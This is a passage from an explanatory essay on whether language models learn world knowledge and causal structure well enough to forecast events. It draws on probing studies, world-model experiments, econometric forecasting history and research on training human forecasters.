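If pretraining has already built the knowledge, researchers should be able to find it in a model that has had no forecasting training. They usually use a probe, a small and often linear formula, to try to recover some fact from the network's internal activity. The model stays frozen, meaning that its parameters do not change.

The early results concerned simpler worlds than politics. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and their probes could recover the positions of the discs from its internal activations. When they altered this internal representation of the board, the network's predicted moves changed to match. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that linear probes could recover the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of historical events, from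 Meta's Llama 2 models.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests something closer to Sutskever's claim. The researchers showed off-the-shelf language models text generated by hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. An ideal observer of the symbols would keep a running set of probabilities over the hidden states, called a belief state. Linear probes fitted on 1,000 positions in a sequence recovered the belief states well from the language models at another 4,000 positions, and did better than on controls with shuffled or random beliefs.

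Such probes might merely pick up the model's prediction of the next symbol. This cannot be ruled out for one of the processes, Mess3, because its belief states and next-symbol probabilities are linear transformations of each other. The researchers included controls for this possibility in the processes where the two differ. Even so, the result concerns what a model can infer about a small artificial process from its output, and does not show how much a model learns about real institutions such as parliaments or banks.

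### Forecasts from a readout of Wikipedia text

*Forecasting Emerges from Auto-Regressive Pretraining*, a talk at the 2026 ICML forecasting workshop, makes the most direct claim for this side, that a single linear readout from the frozen Qwen3-0.6B yields usable forecasts of numerical series. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) describe what appears to be the same experiment in detail in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*.

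They fed the model 1,920 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens each. At every token, a linear formula reduced the activity of all 28 layers (28,672 numbers) to one number, so each passage became a curve with 512 points. They adjusted the formula until the curves resembled real time series from a bank of 10,000, without specifying which passage should match which series. The closest matches to the finished curves included 686 different real series. That number fell to 54 with a randomly initialised network in place of the pretrained one, and to 4 with random tokens in place of Wikipedia text.

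The forecasting test used 500 real series, with the first 256 points of each revealed. For each series, the forecast was the rest of whichever of 10,000 text-derived curves best fitted those points. The mean squared error was 1.91, compared with 2.27 for repeating the last known value.

That is 16% lower, but the readout had the lower error on only 37% of the series. Its average is better because it won by large margins, mostly where a series shifted level or followed a trend. Repeating the last value is also a weak baseline. On pure noise, its squared error is twice that of always forecasting the average. The experiment does show that training on ordinary text gives a network some ability to detect trends and repetition, and when Roger and colleagues then trained on numerical series, a randomly initialised network needed 6.8 times as many steps to match the pretrained one. But they say that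 the geometry of the model's representations carries over, not "semantic knowledge", and detecting trends falls far short of modelling why donors cut aid.

The narrower claim is also in dispute. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) removed or replaced the language model in several forecasting systems built around one, and their accuracy stayed the same. On the other side, *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that models prompted to classify time series did about as well as chance, with an average F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy, at most 1) of 0.15 to 0.26. Linear probes of the same models' internal representations reached 0.61 to 0.67, so a model can evidently represent a pattern that it fails to put into words.

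### What models hold back about their own forecasts

The same kind of gap appears in event forecasting. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) had two general models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, answer questions from Chandak and colleagues' dataset with news articles in the prompt. They trained probes on about 12,000 of the answers to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer would prove right. They then compared the probes' predictions with the models' stated probabilities on 2,960 answers to other questions.

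The table adds their results for Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model that did have forecasting training. AUROC measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
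| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |

In the two general models, the probe discriminates clearly better than the stated probability, but in the model with forecasting training, the two discriminate about equally well. This is what one would expect if forecasting training mostly taught models to report information they already represented internally. The evidence is only suggestive, because Eternis-Forecaster is based on Qwen3-8B, not a GLM model, and a fair comparison needs the same model before and after training.

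There are other reasons for caution. In some cases the reasoning given to the probes already stated an answer or a probability, which could have given them an unfair advantage. Without those cases, the probes' lead in AUROC held up for GLM-4.5-Air, at 0.110, but shrank to 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, with a margin of error that included zero. The probes also needed thousands of resolved questions for training, so some learning from outcomes did take place, though only in a small classifier. Finally, the probes predict whether the model's own answer is right. *No Answer Needed* reports that probes can make similar predictions on trivia questions before the model has written a word, again better than the model's stated confidence. Trivia involves no future events, so the signal may reflect the model's general familiarity with a subject.

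A probe can also recover information almost perfectly when the model does not use it, as Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) warn in *When and How Long?*. Researchers can check whether the model uses it by changing the model's internal activity and seeing whether the output changes, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello board and Merchant and Levy did with their date-conscious features. The Wikipedia curves have not passed such a test, so they show what a researcher can extract from the network, which may be more than the network uses.

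### Predicting the results of experiments

Most of the evidence so far concerns tracking a state of affairs. Predicting the result of an experiment is a more demanding test, because it requires predicting the effect of an intervention.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4, which has no known forecasting training, could predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In such experiments, researchers show different texts to randomly chosen groups and compare the groups' answers. GPT-4 predicted how people would respond to each text, and the difference between these predictions gave a predicted effect. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's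 training text ended, so memorization is an unlikely explanation.

This is the best evidence that text alone can teach something about interventions, and it counts against the view that only rewards for outcomes could. But the field suits a language model unusually well, because the intervention is a text and the effect is what people say after reading it, which even Sutton would expect a language model to predict. Correlation also doesn't measure whether predictions are the right size, so predictions that are all three times too large can still correlate perfectly. GPT-4's success with survey answers is weak evidence of how well a model would predict the effects of cutting a country's aid, which changes budgets, loyalties and food prices.

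### General models in forecasting tournaments

People who doubt that forecasting needs its own training can also cite tournament results. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a regular Cup for amateur and professional forecasters. The company Mantic entered an AI system in the summer of 2025, and in the autumn edition the system beat both the community's combined forecast and most of the professionals. Mantic's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, published in March 2026, says that Mantic achieved these results without fine-tuning. Agents built on language models gathered material on each question, and an off-the-shelf model turned it into a probability.

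Mantic tested the open model gpt-oss-120b, before any forecasting training, on a separate set of yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament for AI systems. Given the same kind of research, the model averaged 38.6 on a logarithmic scale where answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. This means that the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes was 65%. Stating the previous tournament's base rate for every question scores 22.3, or 58%, and the best general models scored just under 46, or about 69%. Mantic later trained gpt-oss-120b to about the same level as those models, so forecasting training can evidently make up for a weaker starting point.

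General models are fairly well calibrated. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tests models on events from live prediction markets and reports small calibration errors for the leading ones. Developers can also correct confidence outside the model. The system in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* runs each forecast five times, averages the results on a log-odds scale and then applies Platt scaling, a standard statistical correction for probabilities that are too high or too low.

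It is harder to say how much credit pretraining deserves for this, because the companies that make these models also train them to follow instructions and to reason through problems in mathematics and code. Mantic says only that, to its knowledge, nobody had explicitly trained the models it used to make forecasts, and its research agents also supplied recent news. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns about claims that models match humans, since outcomes can leak into tests in many ways and success on a test may not carry over to real use. Leakage is less of a worry in a live tournament, where nobody knows the outcomes yet. The tournament results therefore show that a system can forecast about as well as good human forecasters without forecasting training, which is evidence against the view that such training is the only route to a useful model of events.

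### When the model misremembers the past

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* also lists more accurate internalisation of knowledge among the things models still need. If forecasts draw on knowledge stored during pretraining, errors in that knowledge should show up in the forecasts. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, looked for this effect in four leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one example, a model correctly recalled that the actress Anna Sawai had won an Emmy, but dated the ceremony a week too late.

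They collected 1,300 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that had resolved in 2023 or 2024, tested each model's recall of the outcomes, and graded each answer as wrong, partly right or fully right. For each new question, they found the ten most similar old ones and checked whether a model with good recall of those also forecast the new one well. All four models answered the same questions, so the analysis could compare them question by question and keep hard questions from distorting the result.

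Models with better memory of similar events made better forecasts. Memory of unrelated events showed no such link, which suggests that specific knowledge matters as well as the model's general quality. This fits the pretraining view, since the models got that knowledge from text.

The type of error mattered even more. For each of the ten similar events that the model remembered wrongly rather than partly right, the squared error of its forecast was about 0.02 higher. For each event it did not remember at all, the squared error was about 0.007 higher. Fully right memories were no better than partly right ones. A model that misremembers who won a country's last three elections would apparently forecast the next one worse than a model that remembers none of them.

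Bhaskara and colleagues say that they only observed these models, so thin coverage of a subject in the training text could cause both the false memories and the bad forecasts. For questions that were still open, they used the market price in place of the outcome, so a model that correctly disagreed with the market would have counted as wrong. If the false memories do cause the bad forecasts, that limits what either kind of training can do alone. Pretraining supplies the facts, but also some of the false memories. Forecasting training penalises a model for trusting a false memory too much, and may teach it to be less confident on such questions. But the reward is based on the outcome of the event being forecast, so it does not supply the correct fact about the past, such as who won the last election.

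## Whether accurate forecasts need a causal model

The arguments for forecasting training and for pretraining both depend on the assumption that a system can't predict well without learning what causes what. If that is wrong, a model could keep improving at either kind of prediction and still give bad advice. Economists and political scientists compared forecasting formulas long before language models existed, and their results cast doubt on the assumption.

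### One record, two explanations

In a hypothetical record of 100 countries with large debts, 50 took an emergency loan from an international lender, and 25 of those defaulted. Of the 50 that didn't take one, 5 defaulted. A forecaster who knows only whether a country took the loan does best by forecasting a 50% chance of default for those that did and 10% for the rest, which gives a Brier score of 0.17.

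Two explanations fit the record exactly. Loans may cause defaults, because the lender demands spending cuts that shrink the economy. Or loans may prevent defaults, but only countries in serious trouble ask for them, and 80% of those would have defaulted without the money.

| | If loans cause defaults | If loans prevent defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of default for a borrower | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of default for other countries | 10% | 10% |
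| Chance of default for a borrower if the lender had refused | 10% | 80% |

In the earlier example of aid cuts, it was unclear whether the cuts had any effect. Here even the direction of the loan's effect is unclear, so two forecasters with identical track records could give a finance minister opposite advice about whether to take it.

Accurate forecasts usually leave some causal questions unanswered. The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes a "Ladder of Causation" with three rungs: seeing, doing and imagining. Forecasts of what will happen belong to the first rung, and questions about interventions belong to the second. The third covers questions such as whether a country that borrowed and defaulted would have survived without the loan. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that for almost all causal models, in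 a precise mathematical sense, complete knowledge of one rung does not settle every question on the rung above. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) uses a different definition of "almost all" and reaches a similar result: substantive causal conclusions without prior assumptions are possible only in a "meager" set of models, a topological term for a negligibly small set.

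A learner could still find the right causal model despite these theorems, for two reasons. The theorems cover learners that only observe, whereas a language model also reads reports of randomised trials, which carry information about the effects of interventions. A learner might also pick the right explanation without proof, for example because it favours simple ones. The theorems rule out a guarantee of finding the right model, so whether learners find it in practice depends on how real forecasters and networks behave.

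### Exchange rates and the forecast of no change

In the 1970s economists developed several theories of what moves exchange rates, and formulas based on them fitted past data reasonably well. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested whether three of these formulas could forecast. All three explained the exchange rate between two countries by differences in their money supplies, incomes and interest rates. Two allowed for prices that adjust slowly, and one of those also included trade balances.

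Meese and Rogoff fitted each formula to monthly data from March 1973 and made forecasts one to twelve months ahead, starting in November 1976. They refitted the formulas every month until June 1981. For the forecasts, they used the actual later values of money supplies, interest rates and the other inputs, which no real forecaster would have. They compared these forecasts with those of a random walk, which predicts that the exchange rate will stay where it is today.

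In the main comparison, none of the three formulas had a lower root mean square error than the random walk at any horizon. The table gives the twelve-month errors, in percent, for a variant that used price levels instead of money supplies.

| Exchange rate | Random walk | Flexible prices | Slow prices | Slow prices and trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Dollar/yen | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
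| Dollar/pound | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Trade-weighted dollar | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

In scattered cases, a formula did beat the random walk. For the yen against the mark, the formula with slow prices had an error of 16.0% at twelve months, compared with 19.4% for the random walk. *Was it Real?*, a follow-up with data to 1984, found only that the formulas did "somewhat less badly" in the Reagan years.

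The best available forecast of the dollar therefore used no economics. It was also a poor forecast, with an error of 18% for the yen over a year, so a better causal model might still have beaten it. But the comparison shows that a partly correct causal model can make forecasts worse. Suppose a variable has a true effect of size *b*, and estimates of that effect are typically off by *e*. Leaving the variable out adds an error proportional to *b*², while including it adds one proportional to *e*², so ignoring a real cause improves the forecast if *e* is larger than *b*.

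Meese and Rogoff doubted that estimation error was the whole explanation, because formulas with coefficients fixed at theoretically plausible values also failed to beat the random walk at horizons under a year. Whatever the reason, a language model rewarded for forecasting exchange rates in those years would have done best by learning to predict no change.

### Four variables and a coup

Political scientists have had more success, also with little causal detail. The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA, tried to predict which stable countries would soon face a civil war, the overthrow of a democracy, a collapse of central government or a genocide. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes the resulting formula.

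"A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability" identified 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003 in countries with more than 500,000 people. For 117 of them, usable data existed from two years before the episode began. The paper compared each of these with three randomly chosen countries from the same region and year that stayed stable, for a total of 351 comparison cases. It selected variables mainly by how well the formula told the two groups apart, and ended with four: the type of regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring states, and state-led discrimination against a minority. With the threshold set so that the formula had the same error rate for stable and unstable cases, it classified over 80% of the cases correctly.

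That figure comes from a test in which a quarter of the cases were countries heading for trouble, but onsets occurred in only 1.9% of all country-years. If the formula catches 80% of onsets and wrongly flags 20% of stable years, it would produce about 15 correct warnings and 196 false ones per 1,000 country-years. The formula is good at separating countries heading for trouble from stable ones, but a warning from it doesn't mean a coup is likely.

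Such a formula is a poor guide to action. Infant mortality, for example, is a good predictor because it reflects poverty and weak public services, among other things. A vaccination campaign that halved infant deaths would lower the forecast risk, but nobody would expect it to prevent a coup. Goldstone and colleagues make a more causal claim about regime type, arguing that countries fall into civil war when divisions within the elite paralyse the government. They may be right, but the formula would have predicted just as well if regime type were only correlated with the real cause.

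In *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019), Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues checked how well the formula held up. Its accuracy varied a lot over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the period Goldstone and colleagues had used to validate it, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which struck autocracies, do not explain the whole decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the drivers of instability change, and they warn against treating successful predictions as proof of a mechanism.

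### Why predictors fail when policy changes

*Econometric Policy Evaluation*, a 1976 paper by the economist Robert Lucas, had given a general reason for such breakdowns. People act on what they expect a government or central bank to do. A statistical relationship measured under one policy partly reflects those expectations, so it can disappear when the policy changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

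His best-known target was the link between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment is 6% when inflation is what people expected, and falls by half a point for every point of inflation above that, because firms mistake rising prices for higher demand and hire more workers. While the central bank aims for 2% inflation, people expect 2%, and actual inflation moves around that level. A forecaster who studies the data finds the rule

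$$\text{unemployment} = 7 - 0.5 \times \text{inflation}$$

and it works well for years. The government then decides to hold inflation at 6%, since the rule implies unemployment of 4%. At first this works. Then people come to expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 6%, and the rule is wrong by two points.

A model can have a good forecasting record and still be open to the critique. Lucas argued that the features that make an economic model good at short-term forecasting are unrelated to its value for judging policies. The rule in the example was accurate as long as the central bank kept its old target, and during those years understanding expectations would not have improved a forecaster's predictions.

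It is harder to say how many real forecasting failures the critique explains. Meese and Rogoff list policy changes among the possible reasons for their result, along with the two oil shocks and shifts in world trade. They add that unstable relationships alone wouldn't necessarily explain why the random walk did better than the models. The instability formula's loss of accuracy could have similar causes if governments and their opponents learned from earlier uprisings, but the loss doesn't show that they did.

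### A taxi driver without a map

Neural networks are far more flexible than a formula with four variables, so they might find causes where simpler methods find only correlations. Researchers can test this in small artificial settings where they know the true structure.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of moves such as "north, north, east". They did not give the transformers the street map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one transformer on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after they randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on routes that wandered at random.

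All three networks had learned the city's streets by the usual measures. Nearly every next move they predicted was a legal turn, and a linear probe could recover the current intersection from their internal activity more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips.

But neighbouring intersections often allow the same next turn, so a network can predict legal moves while confusing one intersection with another. Vafa and colleagues therefore also tested longer sequences of moves. They checked whether the network allows the same continuations after two different routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. For pairs of routes that end in different situations, they took the continuations that are legal after only one route and measured how many the network correctly allowed after that route but not the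 other. Finally, they replaced some of the network's moves with randomly chosen legal ones, as if road closures had forced detours, and counted how often it still completed a valid route.

| Training routes | Next move legal | Same place recognised | Different places told apart | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 20% | 69% | 8% |
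| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 5% | 24% | 52% | 3% |
| Random wandering | 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The networks trained on shortest routes and on traffic-adjusted routes did very well on ordinary trips but almost always failed when one move in ten was a detour. The network trained on random routes handled detours, though it also often failed to recognise a place it had reached by another route. It had the most training data, with 91 million sequences against 31 million for the traffic network and 2.9 million for the shortest-route network. The amount of data probably isn't the main reason it handled detours better, since the traffic network had ten times as much data as the shortest-route network and did slightly worse on detours.

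### Orbits without gravity

A street map describes where things are, so a network could have a perfect one without knowing anything about causes. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) chose a case where causes matter more, the motion of planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions by describing their orbits as ellipses, but he couldn't explain why the orbits had that shape. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained it, and also applied to problems unrelated to orbits.

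A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each given as a sequence of positions. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The model was then fine-tuned to predict the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had already learned something like Newton's law should need very few examples to learn this.

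The network predicted the forces badly. In a larger version of the test, it received two force readings from each new system, so that it only had to work out how force changes with distance. Under Newton's law, force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. Symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, found a different formula for the network's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. One of them, the cosine of a cosine of a single mass, didn't include distance. When the predictions came from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law all five times.

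A broader test measured how the network generalises from little data. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples of a simple function of masses, positions and velocities, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each. If the network represented systems by those properties, the copies should have made similar predictions for physically similar systems. But their predictions often differed between nearly identical systems, and often matched closely for systems that had little in common.

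They also tested three general reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data surely included Newton's law many times. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at 10 of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other moments were poor. The experiment was small and used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but it suggests that a model can learn a law and still fail to recognise where it applies.

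The evidence is better for the claim that learning carries over to new tasks. In the same work, a transformer trained to predict Othello moves learned to identify which player had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, while an identical network without that training reached 75.4%. Yet when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reproduce the whole board, their boards often had mistakes that didn't change which moves were legal. The networks had learned as much about the board as predicting moves required, and this still helped with other questions.

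### The reply from varied data

An advocate of forecasting training can answer that these networks never needed to learn more to predict accurately. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit in the training data was an exact ellipse. A network could have predicted these orbits perfectly by learning Kepler's ellipses and nothing about forces. Real planets do disturb each other, and in the 1840s astronomers found Neptune because Uranus was straying from its predicted path, which they could not have done using ellipses alone.

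The taxi results support this reply, since the network trained on the most varied routes coped best with detours. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where experts, like taxi drivers, visit only a small part of what is possible. A network trained on artificially generated games did well on the team's measures and played almost perfectly after forced odd moves, while one trained on championship games failed at once.

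Advocates who argue from changing conditions rely on the same effect. They expect a long and varied enough series of questions to penalise every shortcut. Richens and Everitt's theorem describes an agent at the end of that process, but nobody knows how much variety the process requires. In *Epicycles All The Way Down*, Krishnan (2025) asks which sets of patterns are diverse enough to rule out the wrong principles, and suspects that the problem is intractable in general. He describes trying to learn poker from wins and losses alone, which gave him decent betting habits but no theory of when to raise or bluff.

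Built-in assumptions can partly replace variety in training. Vafa and colleagues cite a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design, which recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why an ordinary transformer did not. Nobody has comparable laws of politics to build into a forecasting model, so whether it learns a causal model would depend mostly on its training questions.

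### Which questions penalise a shortcut

Forecasting questions differ greatly in how strongly they push a forecaster to learn the correct causal model. Suppose that loans do prevent defaults in the invented record. One forecaster knows this, and another believes that loans cause defaults. Each month the lender has a 1% chance of shutting down for reasons unrelated to its borrowers. For simplicity, a borrower's chance of default is 50% if lending continues and 80% if it stops, whatever the deadline. The second forecaster thinks that stopping would cut the chance to 10%.

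The last column shows how much the mistaken belief adds to the expected Brier score. This increase equals the squared gap between the two forecasts.

| Question about a borrower | Chance that lending stops first | Correct forecast | Mistaken forecast | Added Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it default by next month? | 1% | 50.3% | 49.6% | 0.00005 |
| Will it default within five years? | 45% | 64% | 32% | 0.10 |
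| If lending stops, will it default? | Given | 80% | 10% | 0.49 |

The penalty for the mistake is about 2,000 times as large on the five-year question as on the one-month question. In practice, chance differences between outcomes would outweigh a penalty of 0.00005, so training would never correct the belief.

Questions about whether the status quo will hold for a few weeks therefore teach almost nothing about causes. Vafa and colleagues use a game to show a similar weakness in tests that check only whether a model's next move is legal. Two players drop discs into seven columns, as in Connect Four, but each column holds 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without tracking the board. Similarly, a forecaster who always predicts "no change" is right about most governments in most months without knowing what causes change. In Mantic's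 tournament test, using the same base rate for every question earned more than half the score of a capable model that had done research.

Long deadlines leave time for policies to change and for people to adapt, as in Lucas's example. But they are hard to use in training. If a model's pretraining text ends in mid-2024, it can't learn from a five-year question asked at that date until the answer is known in 2029. Developers could start from an older model with an earlier cutoff, but that model would be weaker.

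Some conditional questions are the best option, but a question of the form "if X happens, will Y follow?" produces a reward only if X happens. Even then, as with aid cuts, the question tests causal knowledge well only if X has an outside cause, such as a quarrel among the lender's own members. Researchers can also make X happen themselves in a simulation.

Shortcuts score badly during rare breaks, such as a pandemic or the collapse of a currency union, because many usual patterns fail at once. These breaks also provide less information than the number of questions about them suggests. Anyone who extrapolated from 2019 would have done badly on a thousand questions about travel, trade and employment in the spring of 2020, but those questions all concern one pandemic. A model could learn that these figures collapsed that spring without being able to predict the effects of the next epidemic.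 To separate the causes, it would need examples of many different kinds of break, which accumulate slowly.

The question about Ukraine's prime minister falls between these types. It concerned a change of government, so naming the incumbent would have been wrong. But its deadline was short, and a model could have answered it from which candidates the news mentioned most, without any account of why the government was changing.

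## What forecasting practice changes in people

Adults who forecast politics already have ideas about what causes wars and resignations. If training makes them more accurate, they may have learned more about the world or got better at using what they already knew. The best evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for geopolitical events. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, assigned its volunteers to training at random, so differences in talent should not explain the results.

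### Forty-five minutes of advice

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Most were American men, and their average age was 36. In the first year, 1,593 of them estimated the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before January 2012, and they could revise each forecast until the question closed.

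Researchers randomly assigned volunteers to no training, a module on imagining scenarios or a module on probability. They also randomly assigned them to work alone, work alone but see other people's forecasts, or join a team. The probability module took about 45 minutes and covered general methods rather than information about particular countries. It taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from polls, models and expert panels, and to watch for overconfidence and the habit of seeking only confirming evidence.

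The table groups the second year's results by when people made their forecasts. Mellers and colleagues use the original Brier score. On yes-or-no questions, it is twice the version used so far, so answering 50% every time scores 0.5.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
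| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training improved the scores of people who worked alone by about 8%, but it helped people in teams only in the middle period. Across all four years of the tournament, the yearly gain for people working alone was between 6 and 12%, which is a lot for less than an hour of teaching. The project put the 60 best performers of the first year, the superforecasters, into elite teams rather than assigning people at random. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams.

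The advice could also mislead. One question asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started from the base rate of about 20% and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. A single surprise is weak evidence about the method, but it illustrates that a base rate can't show whether a particular case will be an exception.

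In its third year the project added a module on politics, which covered the main players, international institutions and norms. The following year it asked trained forecasters to tick the principles they had used for each forecast. Forecasts that used comparison classes were more accurate, but use of the political principles was not linked to accuracy. People chose which principles to use, so they may have used comparison classes more often on easier questions. Still, if the training had worked by teaching people politics, one would expect forecasts that used the political principles to be more accurate too.

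### Better discrimination without new knowledge

Mellers and colleagues found that training improved both calibration and resolution. The gain in resolution is puzzling because the training module gave people no facts that would help them predict which events would happen.

A forecaster's resolution can improve without her learning anything more about the events. In a hypothetical case, half of her questions have an 80% chance of a yes and half have a 20% chance, and she has read enough to know which are which. But on a random quarter of the questions, an irrelevant headline leads her to mix them up. Events to which she gives 80% then happen 65% of the time, and events to which she gives 20% happen 35% of the time. Her Brier score, on the usual scale from 0 to 1, is 0.25, no better than if she said 50% to everything. If she learns to ignore the headlines, her Brier score improves to 0.16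 and her resolution quadruples from 0.0225 to 0.09.

A gain in discrimination is therefore weaker evidence of new knowledge than it seems. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model, BIN, to separate the possible explanations for such a gain. They illustrate it with a forecaster who has to give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. A forecaster who knows nothing else should say 25%.

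- A forecaster who sees the first toss says 0% or 50%. Her forecasts vary, but the variation follows the outcome, and this is *information*.
- A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%. Her forecasts are too high on average, and this is *bias*.
- A forecaster who sees some unrelated toss and takes it for the first one also says 0% or 50%, but her variation has nothing to do with the outcome. This is *noise*.

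For real events, the model treats all the evidence for and against an event, including evidence that has yet to appear, as adding up to one number, *Z\**. The event happens if *Z\** is above zero. The forecaster has her own total, *Z*, which depends on what she has seen and how she reads it. Both follow a normal distribution, and *Z\** has a variance of 1. Then

$$\text{bias} = E[Z]-E[Z^*], \qquad \text{information} = \mathrm{Cov}(Z,Z^*), \qquad \text{noise} = \mathrm{Var}(Z)-\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Z^*)$$

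Nobody can observe *Z* or *Z\**, so Satopää and colleagues look for the values of bias, information and noise that make the observed forecasts and outcomes most likely. They must assume that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise, because a person who knew that her reading of the news was erratic would make her probabilities less extreme, and her forecasts would then look exactly like those of a steadier person with less information.

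The method estimates the values for two groups together, such as trained and untrained people. It then switches one group's values to the other's, one at a time, and calculates how much the expected Brier score improves at each step. These improvements depend on the order of the switches, so the method averages them over all six orders.

### How the gains divide

Satopää and colleagues applied this to forecasts that Good Judgment volunteers made 30 days before a question was settled. They coded each question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, which happened about one time in five. The table shows how much of the first group's expected Brier score each part removes.

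| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teams instead of working alone, untrained | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teams instead of working alone, trained | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters instead of trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Superforecasters instead of untrained people working alone | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

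For people working alone, almost nine-tenths of the gain from training came from less noise and none from more information. Estimated information was 0.34 for both trained and untrained people, on a scale where 1 means omniscience. The project designed the training to correct biases, but bias correction accounts for very little of its effect. Teams gained information, which makes sense because their members shared news articles and argued over them.

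About half of the superforecasters' advantage over untrained individuals came from less noise, a third from less bias and a sixth from better information. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters owe more to discipline than to reading the news unusually well. That may be right, but the superforecasters also knew a good deal more about what was coming, scoring 0.60 on information against 0.32 for the untrained. Because the project picked them for their results, the comparison can't show how much of their advantage came from practice at forecasting.

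The reliability of the split between information, noise and bias depends on the statistical model. Satopää and colleagues tested the model in an experiment where people predicted how computer programs would play a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. Some participants saw more rounds, some saw rounds with random errors, and some saw errors that all ran in one direction. The model correctly attributed the differences to information, noise and bias respectively. It fits the tournament data less closely. The estimates for untrained individuals in the last row imply a Brier score of roughly 0.25, but their actual score was 0.19.

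The BIN model's categories of noise and information are also broader than their names suggest. Noise includes overconfidence, so some of the reduction in noise from training may just come from people giving less extreme probabilities. Information includes both knowing a fact from this morning's paper and understanding why governments fall, and the model cannot separate the two.

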